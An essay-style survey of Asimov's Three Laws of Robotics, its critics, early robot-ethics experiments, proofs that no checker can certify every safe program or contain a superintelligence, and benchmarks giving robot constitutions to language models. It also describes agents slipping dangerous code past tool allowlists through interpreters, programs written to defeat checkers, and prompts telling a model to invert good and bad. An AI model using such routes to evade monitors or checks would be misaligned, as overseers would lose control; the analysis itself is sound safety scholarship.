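- **Protection of supervisors.** A robot must protect the robot in charge of it, even at the cost of its own existence.
- **Programmed duties.** A robot must do the job it was built for unless a higher law prevents it, so that its owner need not repeat every instruction.
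- **The Procreation Law.** A robot may not help to design or make another robot unless the new robot's actions are subject to the laws.

The longer list answers some questions about how robots should deal with each other, but it does not define "injure" or "human being", and each new law adds terms that also need defining. For instance, it is unclear whether a robot that helps to mine copper is taking part in the manufacture of whatever machine the copper ends up in. Clarke expected the added complexity to make the old problems worse and create new ones. He thought that people negotiating a real set of laws would probably end up with vague general statements that no programmer could use.

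Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories disprove their own premise, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The first claim has better support than the second. The stories show that the Three Laws leave important cases open, and Clarke's additions show how quickly a list of rules grows when someone tries to cover those cases. They do not show that every set of rules would fail, particularly for a robot with a narrow job. For example, a factory arm can follow a rule to stop when someone opens its safety gate without having to work out what counts as harm.

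In 2007, McCauley judged the laws impractical as they stood. He wanted roboticists to hold themselves to a standard like the Hippocratic Oath, so that the duty to avoid harm would rest on the people who make robots. Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California had told him that roboticists shared the aims of the laws, but that real safety software was complex and distributed and did not break down easily into a hierarchy of rules.

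### Three different faults

Criticism of the laws often runs together three faults that need different remedies.

One gap is that the First Law forbids harm without defining it. In Asimov's story "Liar!", this leaves unclear whether a disappointing answer counts as harm. Closing the gap requires either defining the term or giving somebody the authority to interpret it.

The ranking of the laws also does not settle conflicts within a single law. Suppose one person orders a robot to open a window and another orders it to leave the window shut. Neither order endangers anyone, so the Second Law requires the robot to obey both. Defining terms more precisely would not help, because both orders are already clear. The robot needs a rule for breaking ties, such as obeying its owner or the person who spoke first. In *The Robots of Dawn*, advanced robots choose at random between equally harmful options,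 which keeps them from freezing but does not make either choice better.

The third is a clear rule with an unwanted result. In *The Naked Sun*, household robots destroy evidence by cleaning up a murder scene, because nobody thought to tell them not to. They understand their duties, and no law conflicts with another. The only remedy is to change the rule or add an exception, which requires somebody to foresee the problem or learn from it.

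A precise definition of a human being improves the laws only if it covers the right cases. The Solarian definition is exact, and a robot can apply it by listening to a few words, but it leaves some people out and so permits their murder.

### How human law copes

Human laws also leave terms undefined. Salge and Polani mention that relatively simple sentences in the amendments to the United States Constitution have led to decades of interpretation, which they offer as evidence that nobody could apply such language mechanically. A defender of the Three Laws could reply that the amendments also show that a short text can govern people for a long time without defining all its words.

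English criminal law provides a close parallel to "Liar!". An Act of 1861 made it an offence to cause "actual bodily harm" by assault, but did not define the phrase. In the 1990s, the courts held that it could include a recognised psychiatric illness, but not mere emotions such as fear or distress. If the robot in "Liar!" had followed that ruling, it could have told Calvin the truth.

This result depended on more than the wording of the 1861 Act. A court with the authority to decide the question heard arguments from both sides and gave reasons. Its decision became a precedent that lower courts had to follow. Parliament could have changed the law if it disliked the outcome. Legal systems also have ways to deal with limited knowledge, such as asking what a person intended or what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

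Asimov's robots have no such institutions. Each robot interprets the laws by itself, often in a fraction of a second, and its interpretation does not bind any other robot. Calvin is the nearest thing to a judge in the stories, and she investigates after something has gone wrong. She can explain how a robot understood the First Law, but her explanation does not become part of the law for the next robot.

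A manufacturer could settle some of what the laws leave undefined by collecting disputed cases, asking a panel to rule on them and sending the rulings to every robot. This would spread a precedent faster than any court can. Bourne mentioned a military version to McCauley, in which soldiers do their best with what they know and a tribunal later decides who was right. But a tribunal can rule only after a case arises, so it doesn't protect the first victim of a bad interpretation. If a million robots run the same program, they may all make the same mistake before the panel meets.

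## Are these the right rules for a machine?

The Three Laws might still be bad rules even if a manufacturer could define every term in them. Some critics object that the laws leave a robot defenceless against cruel people. Others object that the laws give duties to a machine, when the people who build and use it should answer for what it does.

### The robot that could not refuse

Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics* (2008), bases her criticism of the Laws on Asimov's own story *The Bicentennial Man* (1976). Anderson is a philosopher at the University of Connecticut who works on machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that follow moral principles. In the story, a household robot named Andrew learns to carve wood, earns money and goes to court for his freedom. The judge rules that nobody may deny freedom to an object with a mind advanced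 enough to understand and want it. Andrew's brain still contains the Three Laws. When his former owner asks how he can be free, Andrew asks whether human beings are not also bound by their laws.

On his way to the library, Andrew meets two young men who order him to take off his clothes and lie on the ground. They talk about ordering him to take himself apart, because they think it would be fun to watch. Andrew cannot refuse, since the Second Law outranks the Third, and he cannot push them away without risking a breach of the First. George, a member of the family he used to serve, arrives in time. He says the men are threatening his own life and tells Andrew to walk towards them. The men run away, though Andrew says afterwards that he could not have hurt them.

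Anderson compares Andrew's treatment with that of enslaved African Americans. She thinks readers will see by the end of the story that it was wrong to make him follow the laws, and she concludes that Asimov was rejecting them as a basis for machine ethics. The comparison is persuasive, but her conclusion about Asimov is doubtful. Andrew never asks anyone to remove the laws, and five years later Asimov was still recommending them as the only rational way to deal with robots. But Anderson's case against the laws does not depend on Asimov's opinion.

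Her case has two parts, depending on whether the robot has moral standing. A being has moral standing if others must take it into account when they decide what is right. Philosophers have proposed various tests for this, and Anderson applies several of them to Andrew:

- **Sentience.** Jeremy Bentham asked whether a being can suffer. Andrew says that he enjoys carving, and he quivers when the men threaten him.
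- **Self-consciousness.** Immanuel Kant required this. Andrew asks a robot surgeon to operate on him and points out that he is a robot himself.
- **Desire.** Michael Tooley argued that a being can have a right only if it can have an interest which the right would further. Andrew wants to be free.

Anderson argues that if a robot like Andrew has moral standing, the laws are immoral because they make him a slave. But she accepts that nobody could easily show that a real robot passed any of these tests. A sceptic could answer that somebody had programmed the robot to say whatever it said about its feelings.

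### From robots to people

Anderson therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that robots have no moral standing, and turns to Kant's view of animals. Kant believed that people owe nothing to animals directly and may use them for human ends. He still condemned cruelty, because someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". He thought a master should keep a faithful old dog until it dies, since treating the dog as he would treat a loyal servant helps him do his duty to people.

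Applied to robots, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who mistreat something that resembles a human being are more likely to mistreat human beings.
2. Intelligent robots will resemble human beings in how they look or behave.
3. The Three Laws allow people to mistreat robots.
4. Rules for robots should not encourage people to mistreat one another.
5. The Three Laws are therefore unsatisfactory, even if robots have no moral standing.

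Anderson argues that people may make a robot work for them but may not abuse it, the same rule Kant gives a dog's owner. The argument does not require people to treat robots as equals.

The first step is a claim about human psychology, and Anderson supports it with Kant's authority and a scene from the story. When George arrives, one of the young men calls him "pudgy", which she takes as a sign that cruelty to the robot has led to cruelty to a person. But a man who bullies robots may well have been rude to people all along. To find out whether abusing robots makes people crueller to each other, researchers would have to assign people at random to abuse a robot or to do something harmless with it, then compare how the two groups treated other people.

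Anderson argues that rules should require respect for a being without moral standing if there is "any chance" that people would otherwise treat each other worse. This threshold is so low that it might rule out violent computer games and plays in which actors pretend to beat each other. It also leaves out the risk that a robot that can refuse orders it considers abusive may sometimes refuse a good one, such as an order to enter a burning building.

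The third step is weaker than it looks because the rules for robots are separate from the rules for people. A law that stops a robot from resisting does not give anyone permission to attack it. People protect dogs by punishing cruel owners, and Asimov's characters choose a similar remedy for robots. George asks in a speech whether, if robots have three laws to protect men, men might have "a law or two to protect robots". The legislature eventually bans orders that harm robots, under certain conditions, without changing the Three Laws.

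Anderson could reply that such a ban comes too late for a robot alone on a country road. In the story, George's son warns Andrew that the ban is mostly unenforceable. A small change to the Second Law would do more, by letting a robot decline an order to damage itself unless human safety required it. The First Law could stay the same, because the robot could decline without harming anyone. Kant's argument, if it succeeds, therefore supports adding an exception to the laws rather than abolishing them.

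### Rules for people

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together a group of roboticists, lawyers, artists and social scientists, who drew up five principles of robotics. The principles are usually named after one of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints them with the group's commentary. The group objects mainly that Asimov's laws tell robots how to behave "as if they were people", although the real subjects of any law must be the humans who design and use robots.

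If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, a court can fine the company that built the robot or the shop that sent it out, or order either to pay the hospital bill. Imposing these penalties on the robot would serve no purpose. A company that could blame the robot would also have less reason to make the next one safer.

Two American engineers, Robin Murphy and David Woods, had made a similar complaint in 2009. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) quotes Woods as calling the usual cultural view of robots "anti-people, pro-robot". He and Murphy wrote three laws of their own. According to Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, the British group also meant its first three principles as corrections of Asimov's laws, so the three sets can be compared line by line:

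| Asimov | Murphy and Woods | EPSRC principles |
|---|---|---|
| A robot may not injure people or let them come to harm. | People may not deploy a robot unless it and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. | Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security. |
| A robot must obey people. | A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles. | People, not robots, are responsible. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable. |
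| A robot must protect itself. | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly and respects the other two laws. | Robots are products. Their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security. |

Murphy and Woods wanted rules that engineers could follow with existing technology. A developer might satisfy their law on deployment by fitting a robot with a recorder like an aircraft's black box, preparing an emergency plan and making sure the robot returns home if it loses its radio signal. Under their law on roles, a robot could ignore a hacker and politely ask a junior employee to have a superior confirm an order. A robot guard could also ignore an intruder's order to do nothing.

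Although Murphy and Woods's rules are meant to keep people responsible, their law on self-protection calls for more autonomy. They were thinking of machines such as bomb-disposal robots, whose operators work at a distance, often tired and with a delay on the line. A robot that had to wait for permission to avoid a ditch would fall in before the operator could respond. But once a robot can act by itself, people need a reliable way to take over from it, and sudden changes of control have contributed to accidents with other automated systems.

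Only one of Murphy and Woods's laws, the one on deployment, places a duty directly on people. *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that their laws, like Asimov's, assume a robot that can make moral decisions. The objection has some force, since a robot needs judgement to decide what response suits a child, a police officer or a thief. Their term "appropriate" is also no better defined than Asimov's "harm". Unlike Asimov's laws, however, theirs leave the engineers answerable if the robot's judgement is poor.

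The EPSRC group went further in treating robots as ordinary goods. Its fourth principle is that designers should not use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users, for example by selling a lonely person a toy that seems to need expensive accessories. The fifth is that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Boden and colleagues suggest a public register, like the British register of car keepers, so that an injured person would at least know where to start.

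The committee's practical worries also shaped the principles. Bryson, who helped to write them, recalls that officials feared the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Most of those present wanted to rule out killing altogether, but they added the exception for national security because armies already used robots as weapons, and a principle that everyone knew to be false would have carried less weight.

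Naming a person responsible for a robot does not solve every problem. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that if robots are not responsible, using them means replacing agents who are. Suppose a care home replaces its night nurse with a robot. The nurse could notice that a prescription looked wrong and refuse to give it, knowing that she might have to explain herself. The person registered as the robot's owner may be asleep far away and unable to step in.

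Rules addressed to people also have to specify what the robot should do. A manufacturer that must build a safe robot has to decide when the robot will stop, whom it will obey and which risks it will take. The First Law could be part of that specification, as it is in Asimov's fiction. The EPSRC group is right that a robot cannot be a defendant, but this doesn't show that the laws are bad instructions for an engineer.

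### What the original laws get right

Most people would want a powerful servant, like the knife in Asimov's example, to be safe first, useful second and durable third. The laws set out these priorities in a few lines that a child can remember, unlike safety standards. Clarke criticises the laws but grants that they are simple and contain guiding principles found in many ethical systems. In "Evidence", another story from *I, Robot*, Calvin remarks that someone who obeys all three may be a robot or may be "a very good man". The likeness is imperfect because a good man obeys people with proper authority, while a robot has to obey anyone.

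The ranking also protects people in a way that rules about responsibility do not. Suppose a man orders his household robot to push his business partner down the stairs. Under the EPSRC principles the man is to blame, and the register helps the police to find him, but the partner may be dead. Asimov's robot refuses the order, even if its owner is willing to go to prison. To satisfy the EPSRC principle on complying with the law, a designer could build in the same refusal, but the First Law also prevents the owner from overruling it.

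Putting safety above orders is harder to defend when the only person at risk is the person giving the orders. In *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be*, published in The Conversation, the philosopher Tom Sorell, another member of the EPSRC group, describes an elderly person who wants to go for a steep walk. Falls are common after 65, but a competent adult may reasonably prefer that risk to constant supervision. The First Law would require the robot to interfere. Sorell accepts that the laws suit a robot whose main purpose is to keep someone safe, but many care robots are meant to help people live independently.

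A narrow exception would answer his objection. The robot could respect a competent adult's decision to risk minor injury to herself, but still refuse to endanger anyone else. The owner could then take her walk, though she could not order the robot to leave an injured neighbour on the path.

### Moral subject or tool

The two objections rest on different ideas of what a robot is. Anderson thinks a robot might be a moral subject, a being that others can wrong, and she wants machines to use ethical principles to guide their own decisions. The EPSRC group considers a robot a tool. If its designers limit what it can do, the designers are following a moral principle, and the robot is just a well-made product.

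Even so, Bryson and Anderson agree about a robot like Andrew. Bryson holds that owning a person is always wrong. Since manufacturers make robots to be owned, she concludes that they must not make any that are persons. Anderson would give Andrew rights and better principles, but Bryson would not have let anyone build him. She does not claim that such a robot is impossible. She compares giving a robot the capacity to suffer with fitting faulty brakes to a car.

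Her solution depends on manufacturers knowing when they are about to create a person, and Anderson's discussion of moral standing suggests that they may not know. If someone built an Andrew by accident, a ban on building him would not settle how to treat him. But if robots remain tools, rules to protect their dignity could distract people from the company that sold a dangerous one.

Anderson and Bryson also worry about robots that resemble people, but for opposite reasons. Anderson fears that people will be cruel to such robots and then to each other, while Bryson fears that people will care too much about the robots, perhaps hiring a house sitter to keep one from being lonely. Making it obvious that a robot is a machine would reduce both dangers. It would also weaken Anderson's Kantian argument, which depends on the resemblance.

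Each side would keep some of the laws. Anderson would let people give orders to a robot without moral standing, provided they did not abuse it, and would free a robot like Andrew from the duty to obey. She would also keep the duty not to harm people, but as one of several duties that a machine weighs against each other, with no fixed ranking. In a later interview, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues likewise reject "preloaded hierarchical laws" as the basis for ethical machines.

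The EPSRC group would turn the First Law into a safety requirement for manufacturers. It would replace the Second Law's obedience to anyone with compliance with the law of the land. The group regards a robot as property, with no self for the Third Law to protect. Owners may want to guard a robot against thieves and vandals, as they would a house or a car, but the group decided that nobody should arm a robot to defend itself, even with a taser.

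## Can a program work out whether an action breaks the First Law?

A robot can follow the First Law only if it can predict whether an action will lead to harm. Engineers have built such checks for small, simple worlds by defining harm narrowly. Computer scientists have proved that no program can do this check correctly for every other program, even with a flawless definition of harm.

### Files that must survive

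In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn the law into something a program could test. They were interested in "softbots", software robots that carry out a user's requests on a computer. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90% might do so by deleting irreplaceable documents.

Their softbot was a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. They gave it two kinds of constraint:

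- **Dont-disturb.** If a condition is true at the start, no action in the plan may make it false, even briefly.
- **Restore.** If a condition is true at the start, it must be true again when the plan ends, unless the goal itself rules that out.

Suppose the user sets this dont-disturb constraint: every file is either on the disk or backed up on tape. The softbot, looking for space, considers deleting "paper.tex", which has no backup. The planner compares each effect of the deletion with the constraint and finds a conflict. It then tries four remedies:

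1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no damage. This fails, because the file still exists.
2. **Confront.** If the action has the bad effect only in certain circumstances, the planner can prevent those circumstances. This fails too, because deleting a file always removes it.
3. **Evade.** The planner can add a step that keeps the constraint true. Here it can copy the paper to tape before deleting it.
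4. **Refuse.** Otherwise the planner drops the action and looks for another way to free space.

Dont-disturb constraints rank above the user's orders, as the First Law ranks above the Second, so if no safe plan exists, the softbot disobeys the order. Restore constraints rank below orders. A softbot that has to uncompress old mail to search it should compress the mail again afterwards, but if it can't carry out the user's order without leaving one file uncompressed, it carries out the order and leaves that file uncompressed.

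A program can check an action quickly, in time proportional to the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Finding a plan that passes this check may take much longer, and in some cases the search never ends.

Weld and Etzioni left the user to decide what counts as harm. Their planner protects only the conditions that somebody has written down, and it cannot distinguish a doctoral thesis from a shopping list. The constraint above protects a file's existence but not its contents, so a softbot could free space by replacing the file with an empty one of the same name. The planner also works only if its information is complete and correct, its actions have predictable effects, and nobody else changes the world. Weld and Etzioni subtitled their paper "a call to arms" and did not claim to have found the right way to formalise the law.

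In "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", Weld and Etzioni did not solve the problem of the inaction clause. They considered letting a constraint cover other people's actions as well as those of the softbot (a software agent), so that it would try to stop a user from deleting an irreplaceable file. But a softbot that doesn't know what people are trying to do might tidy up while they are still working. It might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

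### A robot that looked ten seconds ahead

Twenty years later, three roboticists built a machine that intervened to prevent harm. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a robot that simulates each move open to it, predicts what will happen to itself and to others nearby, and scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). They illustrate the method with a robot and a person who is walking towards a hole:

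| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in. |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in. |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They bump into each other before the person reaches the hole. |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in. |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move least dangerous to the person, which here means blocking the way. The First Law therefore has strict priority over the Third, and the Second is left out because nobody gives the robot orders. The rule also resolves a conflict within the First Law, because the robot accepts a minor collision to prevent a fall.

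For the experiments, the researchers used small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. The hole, 60 centimetres square, existed only in software. Robot A, named after Asimov, had to drive past it to a goal. Robot H, which stood in for a human, could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole.

A laptop ran A's simulations about 600 times faster than real time. A updated its predictions every half-second, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of events between updates, enough to test about 30 moves for 10 seconds each. An external tracking system supplied the robots' positions.

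Because there were so many moves to compare, the researchers replaced the hand-written scores with a formula. One term drew A towards its goal, and a stronger one drew it towards any robot in danger. A added the two, so the working robot resembled Speedy, which balances its laws like forces, more than a robot that applies its laws in order of rank.

On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its route, drove into H's path and made H swerve, then carried on to the goal. This worked in every run, although the paper does not give the number of runs.

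The researchers then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once, from equal distances. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both only 9% of the time. In roughly four runs out of ten it saved neither, although it had easily saved one robot when only one was in danger.

The cause was that A's predictions gave it no reason to prefer either robot, so it tried to rescue both at once and ran out of time. Its controller also kept no memory from one half-second to the next, so nothing made A continue a rescue it had begun. Most of the successes happened by chance. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so A sometimes detected danger to one of them first and went to help it.

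A rule such as "choose one at random and stay with it" would presumably have saved at least one robot in most runs. Winfield and colleagues left such a rule out because they thought the choice belonged to ethics rather than engineering. That reason is understandable when a rule would favour one kind of person over another, but it is less convincing here, since few ethicists would object to choosing at random when the alternative is to save nobody.

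The experiment shows that a simple machine can predict and prevent a harm that its designers have specified. It involved one kind of harm in one known place, and A's predictions were based on H continuing in a straight line. The rescue also depended on H swerving to avoid a collision, which a distracted person might not do. On his blog, Winfield (2014) wrote that the robot "appears to implement" the First and Third Laws, but he did not claim that an ethicist would call it ethical.

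Three years later, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given a real robot even limited moral principles. They continued to use simulation and, in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, contrasted it with methods that verify statements in logic.

Writing explicit rules correctly is still hard. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translate four legal statements into executable code. Three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule, and two of those placed a duty on the wrong people. Newer models may do better, but a checker that correctly applies a mistranslated law will still approve the wrong actions.

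### Harm and the halting problem

Even if programmers had the missing definition of harm and could write it down without error, a checker would still face a limit that Alan Turing discovered in 1936. He proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose that a program D could always predict correctly whether a program will stop. A programmer could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code and does the opposite of what D predicts. G loops forever if D predicts that it will stop, and stops if D predicts that it will run forever. D is wrong about G in both cases, so D cannot exist.

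*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already brought the halting problem into machine ethics. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, whose argument goes back to a 2016 preprint, applied it to machines far more intelligent than people. They imagine a perfect harm-checker, which takes any program and its input and always reports correctly whether running the program would harm anyone. Now take any program P and build a new one with two steps:

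1. Run P in isolation, so that P itself cannot affect anybody.
2. When P stops, injure someone.

The new program is harmful if P stops, but harmless if P runs forever, since the new program then never reaches its second step. A perfect harm-checker could therefore be used to work out whether any program P stops. No program can do that for every P, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

The argument holds for any definition of harm, as long as a program can cause at least one harmful event. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine can run any program on any input. They conclude that no single method can always block such a machine when it would do harm and let it act when it wouldn't.

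The Max Planck Society publicised the paper under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* and quoted Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, calling the containment algorithm "unusable". These claims are stronger than the paper's, which allows for approximate checkers with an error rate as small as one likes, though never zero.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk point out that the proof concerns a checker that must handle every possible program, whereas engineers want to know about a particular one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Designers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

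Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the suggestion to restrict the programs. They argue that a machine capable of helping with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under the restrictions that make verification possible. This may be true, but it is a judgement about what useful machines will need and does not follow from the halting problem. CSER makes the stronger point that a machine able to run any program need not run programs at random. But it concedes that complex systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

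### Why no rulebook is complete

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that a checker does no better with written rules, even with unlimited time to look for evidence that they apply. He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides, from the code, whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for programs to allow and another for programs to refuse.

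His theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The programs are in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
- The rules judge a program only by its visible behaviour, such as what it publishes or whether it performs a forbidden operation.
- Each rulebook is finite, and every verdict has to come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

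Under these assumptions, no pair of rulebooks can correctly sort all programs by whether they ever perform a forbidden operation. The difficulty lies only with the safe programs. If a program performs the operation at step 5,000, that number is a certificate that the program is unsafe, because anyone can run it for that many steps and check. No rulebook can supply a certificate of safety for every safe program, since a program that has not yet performed the operation may still do so at the next step.

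For example, a program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and perform the forbidden operation if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture states that no such number exists above 2, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture remains unproven, so no gatekeeper can currently certify the program as safe, even though it is short and easy to read.

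If somebody proved the conjecture, the gatekeeper could add the proof to its rulebook, but it would still fail to certify other safe programs. Pérez-Acle constructs such a program for any rulebook that makes no mistakes. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would perform the operation and the certificate would be wrong. A rulebook that makes no mistakes therefore never certifies it, so the program searches forever and is safe because it never performs the operation. Adding a rule to certify this program creates a new rulebook, which fails to certify another safe program.

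Pérez-Acle finds a worse difficulty with duties to act, which he connects with the inaction clause. One example is the rule that a program must eventually answer every request. Watching the program cannot prove that it breaks or obeys this rule, because a program that has not answered yet may only be slow, and one that has answered a million requests may ignore the next. No rulebook can be complete, either for proving breaches or for proving compliance.

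The comparison with the inaction clause is loose, however, because a drowning person must be rescued in time, not just eventually. If the rule requires a response within a fixed number of steps, a missed deadline proves a breach. A duty with a deadline is then like a prohibition in that watching a program run can reveal any violation but cannot confirm compliance for every program that will always comply.

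### Checkers that can still work

These results rule out a checker that is always right, always gives an answer and works on every program. A designer can give up any one of these three properties.

The safest concession is to refuse programs the checker cannot clear. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work whenever there is a checkable list containing everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. The list may leave out other safe programs. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's core, works this way and rejects some harmless ones. Proof-carrying code instead requires each program to come with a proof that it is safe.

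A hospital could apply the same idea to a delivery robot by accepting only programs made up of simple steps, such as "go to ward 3" and "wait for the nurse", with no loops. A checker could then go through every step. It would reject more complex programs that were equally safe, but the hospital might never need them.

The restriction has to apply to everything the robot can use. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study AI agents that consist of a language model and the tools it can operate. They show that a list of approved tools gives little protection if one of them is an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives. The agent can pass a dangerous program to the interpreter as data while using only approved tools.

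A checker can also refuse too often. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that a deterministic system that never makes a false claim, and that people trust never to make one, cannot match human reasoning about whether particular programs halt. A cautious checker may therefore give no answer about a program that a person could prove safe.

A time limit makes every case decidable, at least in principle. A checker can run a program in isolation for an hour to find out whether it will do something forbidden within that time. But a checker that is always right cannot always be much faster than running the program. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction that left the program enough time to do this would be wrong.

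Real computers have finite memories, so in principle a checker could run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But a program with just 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, and working through them all at a billion steps a second would take around 40 trillion years. Franco and Gershenson likewise find that an agent's safety is decidable when its memory and running time are limited, but still intractable in the worst case.

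Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Watching for only 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none that he could identify. He then wrote programs to defeat eight checkers. Seven failed every time, and the only one that succeeded ran each program for the full time limit. The contrast suggests that the danger lies mainly in code that a person or a capable machine writes to fool the checker, although random programs are not a sample of what real robots run.

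A robot can still check its next move, as Robot A did. Robot A looked ten seconds ahead, in a small arena, for one kind of event, so it did not have to predict what an arbitrary program would do forever. A robot on a busy street would need a far better model of people, and most of its errors would probably come from that model and its definition of harm rather than from the halting problem.

A designer can also monitor the program as it runs instead of checking it beforehand. A monitor between the program and a robot's motors could block any command that would swing the robot's arm into someone. It would need to predict only the effect of the next command, not everything the program will do. This suits the ban on injuring people better than the inaction clause, because a robot that stands by while somebody drowns sends no command for the monitor to block. To enforce the inaction clause, the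 monitor would have to detect the danger and start a rescue itself.

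## What do language models do with the laws when given them as text?

In the mid-2000s, James Kuffner asked how anyone could encode "come to harm" in a computer. A developer can now type the First Law into a language model's instructions and ask whether a robot should hand a toddler a pair of scissors. The model will almost certainly answer no, even without a definition of harm or a list of dangerous objects, because it learned how people use the word "harm" from its training text.

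Language models weaken the old objection that machines cannot read the laws, but the laws are still underspecified. Where the wording leaves something open, a model applies an interpretation it learned in training, and its output may not indicate that others were possible.

Developers can put a constitution, a written list of principles for a language model, in the prompt (the text the model receives before it answers) or use it in training. The AI company Anthropic uses one in a training method called Constitutional AI. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A model answers harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the model rewrites the answer. Developers then train a new model on the rewritten answers. This new model produces pairs of answers, a judge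 model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and developers use these choices for further training.

### The laws against other constitutions

In March 2025, two studies by overlapping teams tested constitutions for robots. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built the ASIMOV Benchmark, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They used AI to generate dangerous situations from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. For example, a report about a child who swallowed a battery might become a scene in which a robot finds a loose battery beside a cot. They also had a model derive constitutions from this material.

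In the companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) compared such machine-written constitutions directly with the Three Laws. They asked a language model to recall 824 works, mostly science fiction, in which a robot or AI makes an important decision. For each decision, the model described the situation, what the machine did, and some better and worse alternatives. This gave 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. In one question, the model takes the role of the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has killed one astronaut and must decide whether to let another back into the ship.

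The test used 51 of these questions, drawn from six works, including "Runaround". Three people labelled each possible answer desirable, undesirable or neutral, and the main scores cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The researchers gave a constitution to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and asked whether each answer violated it. The model scored a point whenever its verdict matched the human label. In a harder version, they also prompted the model to swap its ideas of good and bad.

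| Constitution in the prompt | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 30 | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Three Laws | 370 | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws and Zeroth Law | 472 | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Three Laws, amended once by a model | 650 | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 4 machine-written rules, chosen at random | 335 | 90.5% | 43.9% |
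| 128 machine-written rules, amended ten times | 309,457 | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The fictional machines' decisions agreed with people only 21.2% of the time. Gemini did far better even without a constitution, and the Three Laws raised its score by almost 12 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from a change in the question. When there was no constitution to violate, the researchers had to ask whether each answer was desirable, which they consider harder to judge.

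In the ordinary test, the wording of the constitution made little difference. The Three Laws, one vague sentence about humanity, and a list of nine principles from Anthropic all scored the same. The 128 machine-written rules scored half a percentage point higher than the laws, a difference of one answer out of 189. Gemini could already judge fairly well what people would approve of, and almost any decent text was enough to make it apply that judgment.

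The wording mattered much more when the prompt told Gemini to swap good and bad. A model that follows this instruction can no longer use the sentence about humanity, because the meaning of "best" has been reversed, but it can still work out whether somebody gets injured. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules are more robust for this reason, such as a rule against leaving a fenced area, which a model can apply without any notion of goodness. The Three Laws fall between these extremes, since "injure" is fairly concrete and "harm" less so.

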